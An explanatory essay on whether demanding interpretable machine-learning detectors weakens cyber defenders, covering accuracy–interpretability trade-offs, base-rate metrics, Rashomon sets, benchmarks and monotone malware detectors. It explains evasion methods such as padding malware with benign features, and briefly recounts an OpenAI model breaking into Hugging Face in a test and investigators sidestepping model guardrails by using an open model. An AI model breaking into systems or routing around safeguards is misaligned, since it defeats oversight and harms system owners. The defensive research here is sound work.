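# Does requiring interpretable AI handicap defenders against attackers who face no such requirement?

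## The argument that interpretability handicaps defenders

Banks, email providers, network operators and AI companies use machine learning to find harmful items among a much larger number of harmless ones. A harmful item may be an infected file, a payment with a stolen card, a forged video or a request to a chatbot for help with a crime. A detector gives each item a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors are interpretable models, such as short lists of if-then rules, whose form designers constrain so that a person can follow how they reach an output. Others are black-box models, which people cannot follow because they are too complicated (a deep neural network, or hundreds of decision trees voting together) or because their owners keep them secret.

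Laws, regulators and many researchers call for AI systems that people can understand. Nobody can enforce the same demand on people who write malware, and some in the security field worry about this mismatch, though mostly about regulation in general. Lee (2025), in *From Asymmetry to Parity*, a white paper on AI in cyber defence, argues that privacy and AI rules limit defenders "while attackers operate without constraints". In a shorter article, *5 Steps to Build Safe Harbor for AI-Driven Cyber Defense*, Lee describes response teams that pulled analysts off live hunts to check data-transfer agreements. Brian Williamson, a policy consultant writing for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, recounts how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, during a security test. When the company tried to investigate, the safety guardrails of commercial models blocked its attempts,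 so it ran an open Chinese model instead.

These complaints concern privacy law and limits on use. Neither author discusses interpretability. Applied to interpretability, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A requirement of interpretability narrows the set of models that a defender may use.
2. The best detector in the narrower set catches less than the best detector overall.
3. Detectors that people can understand are easier to evade.
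4. Attackers face no such limit.
5. So the requirement shifts the contest towards attackers.

Whether a requirement narrows the choice of models (premise 1) depends on what it requires, so the evidence is the text of the rule. If the rule demands an interpretable model, the narrowing is a matter of definition. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the training problem roughly as

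minimise over f in F: (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · Penalty(f), subject to Constraint(f)

Here F is the set of candidate models, and the loss measures errors on the n training examples zᵢ. The penalty and the constraint express what people need to follow the model, such as few terms, and C sets how much accuracy the designer would trade for interpretability. Removing models from F cannot lower the smallest achievable training error, but it may leave that error unchanged. Training error is also a poor guide to how well a model will handle future attacks.

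Testing the claim that the narrower choice detects less (premise 2) requires comparing an interpretable model with a rival built with equal care, on the same data. Writers often assert the loss without such a trial. *FeatureLens* (2025), a paper on detecting images doctored to fool a classifier, states in its literature review that greater interpretability often reduces a detector's discriminative power, because simple models miss complicated patterns. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, says more cautiously that organisations might, in some cases, face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejected the idea that the trade-off is necessary. She criticised a chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that shows one quality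 falling as the other rises. The chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. Simple models do sometimes perform better. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, re-examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, and found that a simple linear classifier did better on the same dataset.

Attack experiments can test ease of evasion (premise 3) by giving the same attacker the same knowledge of both detectors and counting how many altered items get past each. Researchers disagree about what to expect. Arp and colleagues warn that attackers may more easily evade a model that relies on only a few features, and short models rely on few by design. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also lists a trade-off between explainability and robustness to attack. But Nadeem, Vos and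 colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, cite early evidence that models that resist manipulation respond more smoothly to their inputs and that people may find them easier to read. Some constraints on a model's form also block a class of attack outright. For example, adding something to the input of a monotone detector can never lower the suspicion score, so padding a malicious file with harmless material does not help the attacker.

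Premise 4 is true if read literally, since no regulator inspects a criminal's software, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. If defenders detect less, attackers gain whether or not they face a similar rule. The premise only rules out an offsetting handicap for attackers. The useful evidence concerns what limits attackers in practice and whether attack tools work any better when their makers cannot understand them.

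Even if every premise is true, the conclusion follows only if defenders lose more from the requirement than they gain from understanding their own detectors. Only a comparison of whole operations over time, including the analysts' work, could show whether they do. Rudin describes a gain from understanding models in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the models helped the team find and repair faults in the data, which led to significant improvements.

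### Four demands that go under one name

People use "interpretability" and "transparency" for several different things. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) describes "transparency" as too overloaded to express a concrete policy objective by itself. NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. Under NIST's definition, a deep network with a well-written caption might count as interpretable, which Rudin would deny.

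A requirement that AI be interpretable can mean any of four things: that the model itself be interpretable, that someone supply a post-hoc explanation of its outputs, that engineers be able to read the internal states of a large model, or that the owner tell outsiders how the detector works. A spam filter could meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

Suppose a company's message filter adds three points for a link to a web domain registered this week and two for a request for gift cards, subtracts four if the sender is in the recipient's address book, and blocks any message that scores five or more. An engineer can check every decision on paper, without needing a second program to explain it or having to read the internal states of a large model. The filter is interpretable even though the company tells outsiders nothing about how it works.

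Now the company replaces the points with a thousand decision trees that vote. Nobody can follow the vote, so the company adds SHAP or LIME, tools that estimate how much each feature of a message contributed to the verdict, and shows the top few to its analysts. This post-hoc explanation leaves the model as opaque as before. According to *GPU-Accelerated Interpretable Generalization for Rapid Cyberattack Detection and Forensics* (2025), designers build most explainable intrusion detectors this way, first optimising an opaque model for accuracy and then adding the explanation. A duty to explain therefore need not stop defenders from using any model they would otherwise choose. However, generating explanations can multiply delay and memory use by 10 to 100, according to the same paper.

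The filter could also be a large language model that reads the message and returns a verdict. As it processes the text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Engineers can train a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of those activations to detect one property of the text, such as impersonation of a bank. They can also train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites the activations as a few active features, many of which people can label. Either tool makes part of the model's internal state readable, but people still can't trace how that state leads to the verdict, so the model is still a black box.

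A company can disclose a model without making it interpretable. It could publish all thousand decision trees in its spam filter, and anyone could download them and still not understand why a message went to the spam folder. Disclosure can also be partial. Experiments on image classifiers in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) indicate that revealing only whether a model has a defence can help attackers.

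The claim that defenders have fewer models to choose from depends on a requirement to use an interpretable model, while the claim that attackers can evade defenses more easily often depends on disclosure. Anyone who makes both claims against a particular rule has to show that it requires both an interpretable model and disclosure.

Rudin distinguishes most sharply between interpreting and explaining. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the computation itself. Researchers usually use "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of the first one's behaviour. If the imitation were perfect, the original would be unnecessary. In practice it is sometimes wrong, and a user who knows that it agrees with the original 90% of the time does not know which 10% to distrust. Even when the two models produce the same output, they may do so for different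 reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS's scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, when it may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. A security analyst could be misled in the same way if an explanation attributed a filter's decision to a message's wording when the filter had reacted to the sending server.

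That argument shows that a simpler stand-in must err somewhere, but its explanation of any given alarm may still be right, and an analyst deciding which alarm to open first may be content with a good hint. Simple model types don't guarantee interpretability either. Nadeem and colleagues found studies that had replaced feature names with integers, which turns a readable model into a black box, and they doubt that one decision tree presented as interpretable was small enough to be so.

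### How to compare two detectors

A detector's detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The handicap from requiring interpretability is therefore the detection rate a defender loses by using an interpretable model instead of the best black-box model on the same task at the same false-positive rate. Researchers should set the threshold before testing, using separate validation data and a very low false-positive rate, as *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) advises, following earlier work.

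Arithmetic explains the "very low". Take a company that scans a million files a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are malicious. A false-positive rate of 1% sounds strict, but on 999,000 harmless files it produces 9,990 false alarms, about ten for every malicious file that exists. If the detector catches 95% of the malicious files, analysts face 10,940 alarms and 950 of them are real. In general, where b is the share of items that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

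precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, f dominates the result. With the detection rate held at 95%, the company's day looks like this:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% | 15.9% | 98.996% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% | 64.4% | 99.895% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90.5% | 92.7% | 99.985% |
| Program that never raises an alarm | 0 | none raised | 0% | 99.900% |

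Accuracy, the share of all files classified correctly, is nearly useless here because a program that labels every file harmless detects no harmful files but is still more accurate than two of the three working detectors.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point with the example of a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which are traces of intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that everyone would stop caring about them.

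The false-positive rate a defender can tolerate depends on how much the detector has to scan. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for malicious software packages that a company ran for 37 days at a setting associated with a 10% false-positive rate. It raised 46 false alerts, which took a few minutes a day to handle. The paper reports 97.12% accuracy for this trial, but no attack occurred during it, so a detector that never raised an alert would have scored 100%.

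High accuracy can also hide a large drop in detection. Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then trained it again with both kinds from Google Play. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.0%, while recall, the share of malicious apps detected, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The first detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, since one of its strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com.

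F1 is more informative. It combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r), so false alarms and misses both lower it. It still depends on the share of test items that are malicious. The detector in the table's top row has an F1 of 15.9%, but it would score 96.9% if half the test items were malicious. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) recommends precision, recall, F1 and the false-positive rate for imbalanced intrusion data only if readers take that share into account when interpreting them.

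The same loss in performance from using an interpretable model can look negligible or severe, depending on how it is measured. Suppose an interpretable model catches 93% of the company's malicious files and the black box catches 95%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Twenty more malicious files get through each day, but accuracy falls by only 0.002 percentage points. If the interpretable model needed a 2% false-positive rate to catch 95%, analysts would have 9,990 more false alarms to review each day.

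All these figures measure performance on clean data, meaning data that nobody has altered to fool the detector. Performance under attack can be very different, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) treats the tension between accuracy and robustness as a central problem for machine learning in security. An interpretable model might perform worse than an opaque one on clean data and better under attack, or the reverse.

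How well a detector performs under attack depends on what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and may only be able to submit items and watch the response. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. They might know which features the detector uses but not how it weighs them. These terms describe the attacker's knowledge rather than the model's interpretability, so a white-box attacker can face a black-box model, for instance after a thief has leaked its code and weights. Arp and colleagues recommend white-box tests where possible, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They found at least partly inappropriate assumptions about attackers in more than half of the 30 leading security papers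 they reviewed. If a study tests an interpretable detector against a white-box attacker and a neural network against a black-box attacker, any advantage for the network may come from secrecy alone.

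## When an interpretable model can match a black box

Narrowing F, the set of candidate models, to F_I, the subset that a person can follow, cannot lower the smallest achievable error on new items any more than on training data. Write R(f) for the risk of a model f, meaning its error rate on new items from the same source as the training data. Then

min over f in F of R(f) ≤ min over f in F_I of R(f)

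because every model in F_I is also in F. The best interpretable model can tie with the best model overall but never beat it.

This settles less than it seems to, because nobody gets to deploy the best model in a set. Defenders deploy whatever their training algorithm picked after seeing a finite sample. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out the consequences with a standard split from statistical learning theory. If f̂ is the model that training picks from F, and R*(F) is the lowest risk of any model in F, then

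R(f̂) = R*(F) + [R(f̂) − R*(F)]

R*(F) is the approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. The difference in brackets is the estimation error, the accuracy lost by using a sample to choose a model. It tends to be larger for flexible sets, which contain more models that fit the sample by chance. Moving from F to F_I never lowers the approximation error but often lowers the estimation error, so the interpretable model is less accurate only if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls.

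Suppose the best black box for a task has a risk of 2% and the best interpretable model 3%. On a modest training set, estimation error adds three percentage points to the black box's risk and one to the interpretable model's, so the interpretable model has the lower total risk, 4% compared with 5%. Estimation error falls roughly with the square root of the sample size, so ten times the data cuts it by a factor of about three for both models. The black box then has the lower risk, 2.9% compared with 3.3%. A small company with a few hundred confirmed intrusions may therefore do better with a simple model on a task where a card network with billions of labelled payments would do better with a complicated one.

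All of this assumes that future items come from the same source as the training data. If the source changes, the inequality still holds for the new data, but training picked its model to suit the old data. An attacker who chooses the inputs changes the target as well. The defender now cares about the worst-case loss

R_att(f) = average over items (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of Loss(f(x′), y) ]

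where x is an item, y is its true label, and A(x) contains x and every altered version the attacker can produce, such as repackaged copies of a malicious file that still run. For a harmless item, A(x) usually contains only x. Some model in F has the lowest R_att, and again no interpretable model can beat it. But ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered items, and the winner on clean data can be far from the best under attack. Defenders who want a low R_att have to train for it, typically by altering items during training and teaching the model to get them right anyway. Researchers call this adversarial training.

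### Many models that are nearly as good

The case for expecting a tie on clean data starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made it measurable. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss L̂ is within θ of the lowest:

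Rashomon set = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set. If F contains 100,000 models and 1,000 of them come within one percentage point of the best, the ratio at that tolerance is 1%.

A large Rashomon ratio makes it likely that a good simple model exists. Suppose k of the models in F are simple and are randomly distributed through F. If the ratio is r, the chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is about 1 − (1 − r)^k. With a ratio of 1% and 526 simple models, the chance is about 99.5%. Semenova and colleagues' full guarantee is that the best training loss among the simple models will be close to the lowest risk in all of F. For F of this size, they calculate that the guarantee holds with 99% probability if there are at least 5,156 simple models at a ratio of 0.1%, 526 at 1%, or 104 at 5%.

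The weak point is the assumption that interpretable models are a random sample of all models. They are not, and Semenova and colleagues call the assumption artificial. If the simple models cluster in one part of F, a large Rashomon set in a different part doesn't help. Another of their theorems instead assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it and that the loss changes smoothly between neighbouring models. The guarantee also depends on which models are nearly optimal on all future data, which nobody can observe. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect check, which is to run several standard learning methods. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may well be large, and searching for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile.

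Detectors raise a further difficulty because harmful items are rare. If the loss is the plain error rate and 0.1% of files are malicious, every Rashomon set with a tolerance of at least 0.1 percentage points includes a program that never raises an alarm, along with many other useless models. The definition allows any loss function, so a defender could count each missed attack as a thousand errors. But a large Rashomon ratio under plain accuracy would not be evidence of a large ratio under this weighted loss.

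*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces large Rashomon ratios to noise in the labels. In the simplest case, each label flips with probability ρ, and a model with true error e has a measured error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. With ρ at 20%, models with true errors of 5% and 6% have measured errors of 23.0% and 23.6%. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 1 percentage point to 0.6, so a tolerance of 1 point admits more models.

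The rest of the path runs through the people who build the models:

1. Noise raises the variance of the loss. For a model that is simply right or wrong on each item, the variance is e(1 − e), which rises from 0.048 to 0.177 for the better model above.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data.
3. Analysts notice the gap in cross-validation and switch to a simpler set of models. On four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees as the researchers added noise.
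4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler set. The researchers observed this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under some assumptions.

Part of the larger ratio therefore comes from analysts shrinking the set of models they search, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later summary of the argument, adds that simplifying helps even when a complex process generated the data, as long as the labels are noisy.

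For security, the source of the noise matters. Whether a person will reoffend or fall ill within a year depends partly on chance, which no model can predict, so models that look equally good are equally good. Chance rarely determines whether a file is malicious, and most of the noise in malware data probably comes from analysts and antivirus engines mislabeling files. Two models that look equally good on wrong labels may differ on the correct ones, so a defender who picks the simpler model could detect less malware without noticing.

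Near-ties can also end when the data shift. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model within ε/2 of the best on old data stays within ε of the best on new data if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most ε²/8. This guarantee covers only tiny shifts. If ε is two percentage points, the limit is 0.00005, so no event's probability can change by more than about half a percentage point. A new malware family that grew from nothing to 1% of all files would exceed the limit. The proof also assumes that a given input's chance of being harmful stays the same, an assumption that attackers undermine when they imitate harmless items.

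### When the restriction costs accuracy

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the Rashomon argument as one of several possible cases. In this case, giving up flexible models adds little approximation error compared with the estimation error it removes. They conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can occur. Abundant data is one condition that favours the black box, as in the card network's case.

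A black box can also have the advantage when a problem is nearly solvable. Under the general square-root rule, estimation error is at most of the order of √(d/m), where m is the number of training items and d measures the flexibility of the set of models. But if some model in the set has a risk near zero, the error can fall like d/m, which is much faster. Take 100 million training items, a black-box set with d = 10,000 and an interpretable set with d = 100. If only the black-box set contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error is of the order of 0.01%, while the bound for the interpretable set is of the order of 0.1%. The black box then does better on both kinds of error, despite being a hundred times more flexible. Detectors that must run at very low false-positive rates may fall into this case.

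Even when a good interpretable model exists, it may be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from the theory of computation, in which a rule flags a program if the program meets all the conditions in group A, all those in group B, or all those in group C. A person can read such a rule. It is logically equivalent to a much longer one that checks, for every way of picking one condition from each group, that at least one of the three holds. With ten conditions per group, the long version has 1,000 of these checks. If some rule of this kind fits the data perfectly, a fast algorithm can learn the long version. Learning the short version takes fewer training examples, but no fast algorithm can do it reliably unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (that RP and NP differ) is false.

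That is a worst-case result, but a milder form of the problem appears in practice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparse structure took significantly longer to train. Longer training is a disadvantage for defenders who retrain often because attackers keep changing tactics.

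### Comparisons on tabular data

Most general comparisons of interpretable models with black boxes use tabular data, in which each column, such as an amount or a country, means something by itself. Images and text raise different problems. Rudin and colleagues hold that most methods perform similarly on tabular data and that logistic regression, a linear model, is often hard to beat. They concede that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy.

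Supporters of interpretable models can cite evidence that simpler models can come close to complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which the main transparent model trailed the best ensemble by less than 5% in accuracy on average, and by less than 0.1 in AUC. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.) The paper calls this gap modest, but a loss of 0.1 in AUC would probably matter to a fraud team.

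The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft researchers developed, is the strongest interpretable candidate for many tables. It learns a curve for each column that turns the column's value into a contribution to the score, then adds up the contributions, so a person can see how much the amount or the country affected the result. It can also include terms for pairs of columns. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to "state-of-the-art black-box models like XGBoost and Random Forest", two methods that combine many decision trees.

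Whether that matches the best black box depends on how good those two rivals are. On *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that researchers keep updating, tuned neural networks and tree ensembles were near the top in mid-2025. By October 2026, the best version of XGBoost ranked 36th of 99 entries, according to the leaderboards in *TabAbax* (2026). Tabular foundation models held the top places. These are large networks trained in advance on many tables, which then use the labelled rows of a new table to make predictions for it.

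The same report gives results for BeyondArena, a larger benchmark that *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced. These are some of the scores on its 98 classification datasets:

| Method | Elo rating | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,405 | 81% |
| RealMLP (neural network, tuned) | 1,206 | 60% |
| LightGBM (tree ensemble, tuned) | 1,143 | 52% |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble, tuned) | 1,109 | 48% |
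| Random forest (tuned) | 962 | 30% |
| Linear model (tuned) | 949 | 29% |
| Random forest (default settings) | 889 | 23% |

The tuned entries also average several versions of the same model. The linear model ties with a random forest but trails Kumo-Tabular by 456 points, which on the usual Elo scale implies that Kumo-Tabular wins about 14 times for every loss. Supporters and opponents of an interpretability requirement could therefore both cite this table, depending on which black box they chose. The gap between interpretable models and the best black box has grown over the past year on benchmarks like these because the black boxes improved.

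Elo exaggerates the difference, though, because it counts wins regardless of margin. The average gap to the best method on each dataset was 31% for the linear model, 28% for the tuned random forest, 22% for LightGBM and 10% for Kumo-Tabular. The linear model was also inconsistent. Its plain average rank was slightly worse than the tuned random forest's, but its harmonic-mean rank, which gives more weight to top finishes, was clearly better (16.6 against 22.0). It was therefore among the best methods on some datasets, as we would expect from the Rashomon argument.

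The linear model is the only interpretable entry on BeyondArena, so these scores can't show how a well-tuned EBM would do. Poor baselines can also make interpretable models look worse than they are. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compared methods on 55 datasets with the EBM's pair terms switched off to save computing time, and acknowledges that this may understate the EBM's performance. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models like the EBM stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many columns acting together.

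These benchmarks are of limited use to a defender, partly because of their metric. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) notes that TabArena scores two-class tasks by AUC, which averages over all false-positive rates, including many too high for any security team to tolerate. Two detectors with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

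The other is the way researchers split the data. *Beyond IID* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have the same payment records. Alice looks for past fraud, so she can test her model on a random sample of the records. Bob wants to stop new fraud, so he has to test on payments later than any in his training data, and a random sample would make his model look better than it is. Most detectors, like Bob's, have to work on new data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on another foundation model, finds that tuned neural networks still perform best on such time-ordered data and on very large tabular datasets, so the black box to beat may not be the one that leads the table.

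### Whether interpretable models resist attack

Some researchers expect interpretable models to be harder to fool, because a model that relies on features people recognise should ignore changes that people would ignore. Part of the evidence concerns the gradients of neural networks. A gradient measures how strongly each part of the input, such as a pixel, affects the output, and a map of these values is a common post-hoc explanation. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) cites work in which robust networks produced maps that were easier to understand, and other work in which training networks to have readable gradients made them more robust. A likely reason is the smoother response to inputs that Nadeem and colleagues mention, which leaves an attacker fewer small changes with large effects. But a network with a readable gradient map is still a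 black box, so these findings provide little evidence about rule lists or scorecards.

Hoedt and colleagues tested an interpretable design on a task far from security, predicting how experts rated 360 film-music excerpts for eight emotional qualities, such as tension and tenderness. Their black box was a neural network that predicted the ratings directly from the audio. Their concept-based model first predicted seven properties that musicians had rated, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then computed each emotion as a weighted sum of those seven predictions. They also built a control with the same seven-unit layer but no training on the musical properties, to check whether the layer alone explained any difference, and made adversarially trained versions of the black box and the control.

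The white-box attack adjusted the sound input up to 1,000 times, each time in the direction that increased the model's error, within a tight limit on the total change. The black box and the control lost the most accuracy. The concept-based model was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks, though its training included no altered inputs.

The concept-based model was more robust but less accurate on clean data. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.73 for the black box, 0.70 for the control and 0.67 for the concept-based model. The adversarially trained networks scored 0.67 and 0.66, so the two routes to robustness reduced accuracy on clean data by about the same amount.

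Some of the concept-based model's robustness may come from extra training data, because it also learned from 5,000 excerpts rated for the musical properties, while the black box and the control learned only from the film music. The test set was small, at about 36 excerpts. Only the model's last step is interpretable, since a deep network still computes the seven properties. Hoedt and colleagues call for broader tests than one model on one task.

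The theory for fully readable models is less encouraging. If a rule list begins "if the file has a valid signature, call it harmless", an attacker who can obtain a signature can get malware past it regardless of the later rules. Hsu and colleagues prove more generally that an attacker who can flip a few features per item can cause a large rise in errors for short rule lists over yes-or-no features. One flip is enough if each rule tests a single feature. They find a similar weakness in linear models when much of the data lies close to the decision boundary.

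The proof assumes that the attacker can freely flip any feature. In practice, some features are harder to fake than others, and a designer can build a short model from the harder ones or constrain the model's form, as in a monotone detector. The theorem also does not compare rule lists with black boxes, which small changes to the input can fool too. It shows that interpretability alone does not make a model robust, but not which kind of model is easier to evade.

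Hsu and colleagues propose that when attackers learn to evade one model, the defender should switch to another in the Rashomon set that is nearly as accurate but decides differently. They tested this with small decision trees by building attacks against the best tree and trying them on the others. The more a tree's predictions differed from those of the best tree, the better it withstood the attacks. But the defence can reveal training data if outsiders see the models. Each additional tree helped the researchers reconstruct the data, and varied trees revealed more than similar ones.

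One clear advantage of readable models is that their owners can find the weaknesses before attackers do. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) that nobody can be entirely sure a neural network works correctly, even when no one is attacking it, and that formally verifying one is extremely difficult at best. Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, could list every alteration that fooled their small trees, and a defender could do the same before deploying one.

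## Malware detection

Malware authors can't change their programs freely to avoid detection, because the altered program must still steal passwords or encrypt the disk. Removing parts of a program risks breaking it, whereas adding to it is easy. One simple constraint on a detector's form exploits this difference, and researchers have measured how much it reduces accuracy on clean data and how much protection it gives.

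### Evasion by adding harmless material

Static malware detectors scan a file without running it. Many reduce the file to a list of features, such as the permissions it requests or the library functions it imports, and learn from examples which features are typical of malware and which of ordinary software. An attacker can leave the malicious code unchanged and add features of ordinary software until the detector classifies the file as harmless.

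Suppose a linear detector for phone apps gives 4 points for sending text messages in the background and 3 for downloading extra code, subtracts 1 point for each of fifty functions common in popular apps, and raises an alarm at 5 or more. A malicious app with the first two features scores 7. If its author adds three of the common functions, the app scores 4 and passes, though it does the same harm.

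*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces this kind of attack back more than twenty years, to a demonstration that spammers could get past filters by adding words typical of legitimate email. Later researchers padded malicious PDFs, which lowered their scores on the PDFrate detector from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. In 2019 Microsoft described an attack that appended text from a computer game to well-known hacking tools until a machine-learning scanner let them through.

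Defences borrowed from image recognition are of limited help in malware detection. They assume the attacker makes only a small change, because the altered picture must still look right to a person. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out that the victim never looks at a program's binary code, so malware authors can add as much as they like.

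The direct remedy is to ban negative weights. The detector would then be monotone, meaning that adding features to an app could never lower its score. The malicious app in the example would score 7 whatever its author added, and the author would have to remove the texting or the downloading to get below 5. But harmless apps would lose the benefit of evidence in their favour. A legitimate messaging app that sends texts and downloads code scored well below 5 under the old detector because of its ordinary functions. It would now score 7 and set off a false alarm, and raising the threshold to 8 to prevent this would let the malicious app through as well.

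### When additions provably cannot help

Gimenez and colleagues worked out the general conditions. Let M be the set of changes an attacker can make, and write P ≤_M P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′. The detector converts a program into features φ(P), computes a score f(φ(P)), and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold τ. It is robust against M if, for every P and P′ with P ≤_M P′,

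f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

No sequence of allowed changes can then get a flagged program past the detector. The definition covers only programs that the detector would have flagged before any changes. A detector that never raises an alarm is perfectly robust in this sense, so a robustness figure means little without a detection rate.

Two conditions together guarantee robustness. The first is that the features are monotone, meaning that allowed changes can raise a feature's value but never lower it. The second is that the score never falls when a feature rises. If P ≤_M P′, the first condition gives φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) for every feature, and the second gives f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). So if P scores at or above τ, P′ does too.

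The proof fails if only the second condition holds. The number of times a byte occurs in a file is a monotone feature because additions can't reduce it, but the byte's share of the file isn't, because adding other bytes lowers it. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes such shares. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files. A monotone neural network using EMBER resisted them on 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

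They also prove a converse, that anyone can rewrite a robust detector as a monotone one by processing its features suitably. Formally, there are functions g and h such that

f∘φ = (f∘h)∘(g∘φ), where f∘h is monotone

Their proof ranks programs by score, but a simpler construction uses the detector's verdict, 1 for an alarm and 0 for a pass, as the only feature. Robustness means the attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0, so this feature is monotone, and the final step copies it. In principle, then, a monotone detector can match the verdicts of any robust detector, given the right features. But the theorem doesn't show how to find them, and the feature used here could be the output of an enormous network that nobody understands.

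Gimenez and colleagues tried to learn suitable features from 1,033 examples of altered malware. Suppose an attacker can replace one Windows command for opening files with an equivalent one. This changes the count of each command but not their sum, so a detector can safely use the sum. The team's system, ERDALT, learns such combinations and feeds them to a monotone network. It resisted the attacks on 96.0% of files, and its AUC was 93.0%, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network. It protects only against the kinds of change in its training examples.

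Another way to get robustness is to use only features that are hard to change and leave the model unconstrained. With the same 40 hand-picked features, monotone decision trees had an AUC of 76.2% and resisted every attack, while an ordinary random forest had an AUC of 94.6% and resisted attacks on 98.5% of files. Gimenez and colleagues considered the forest the best compromise. The attackers knew nothing of the detector's internals and had 60 seconds per attack, so the forest might do worse against a better-equipped opponent. The monotone trees' resistance follows from the proof as long as the assumptions about the attacker hold.

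Constraining a model to be monotone makes it easier to interpret, as does limiting it to a few terms or having it add up separate contributions. If a detector is monotone, an analyst knows that each feature can only count against a file, but not by how much or how the features combine. A network with thousands of non-negative weights is therefore still a black box, even though it is monotone.

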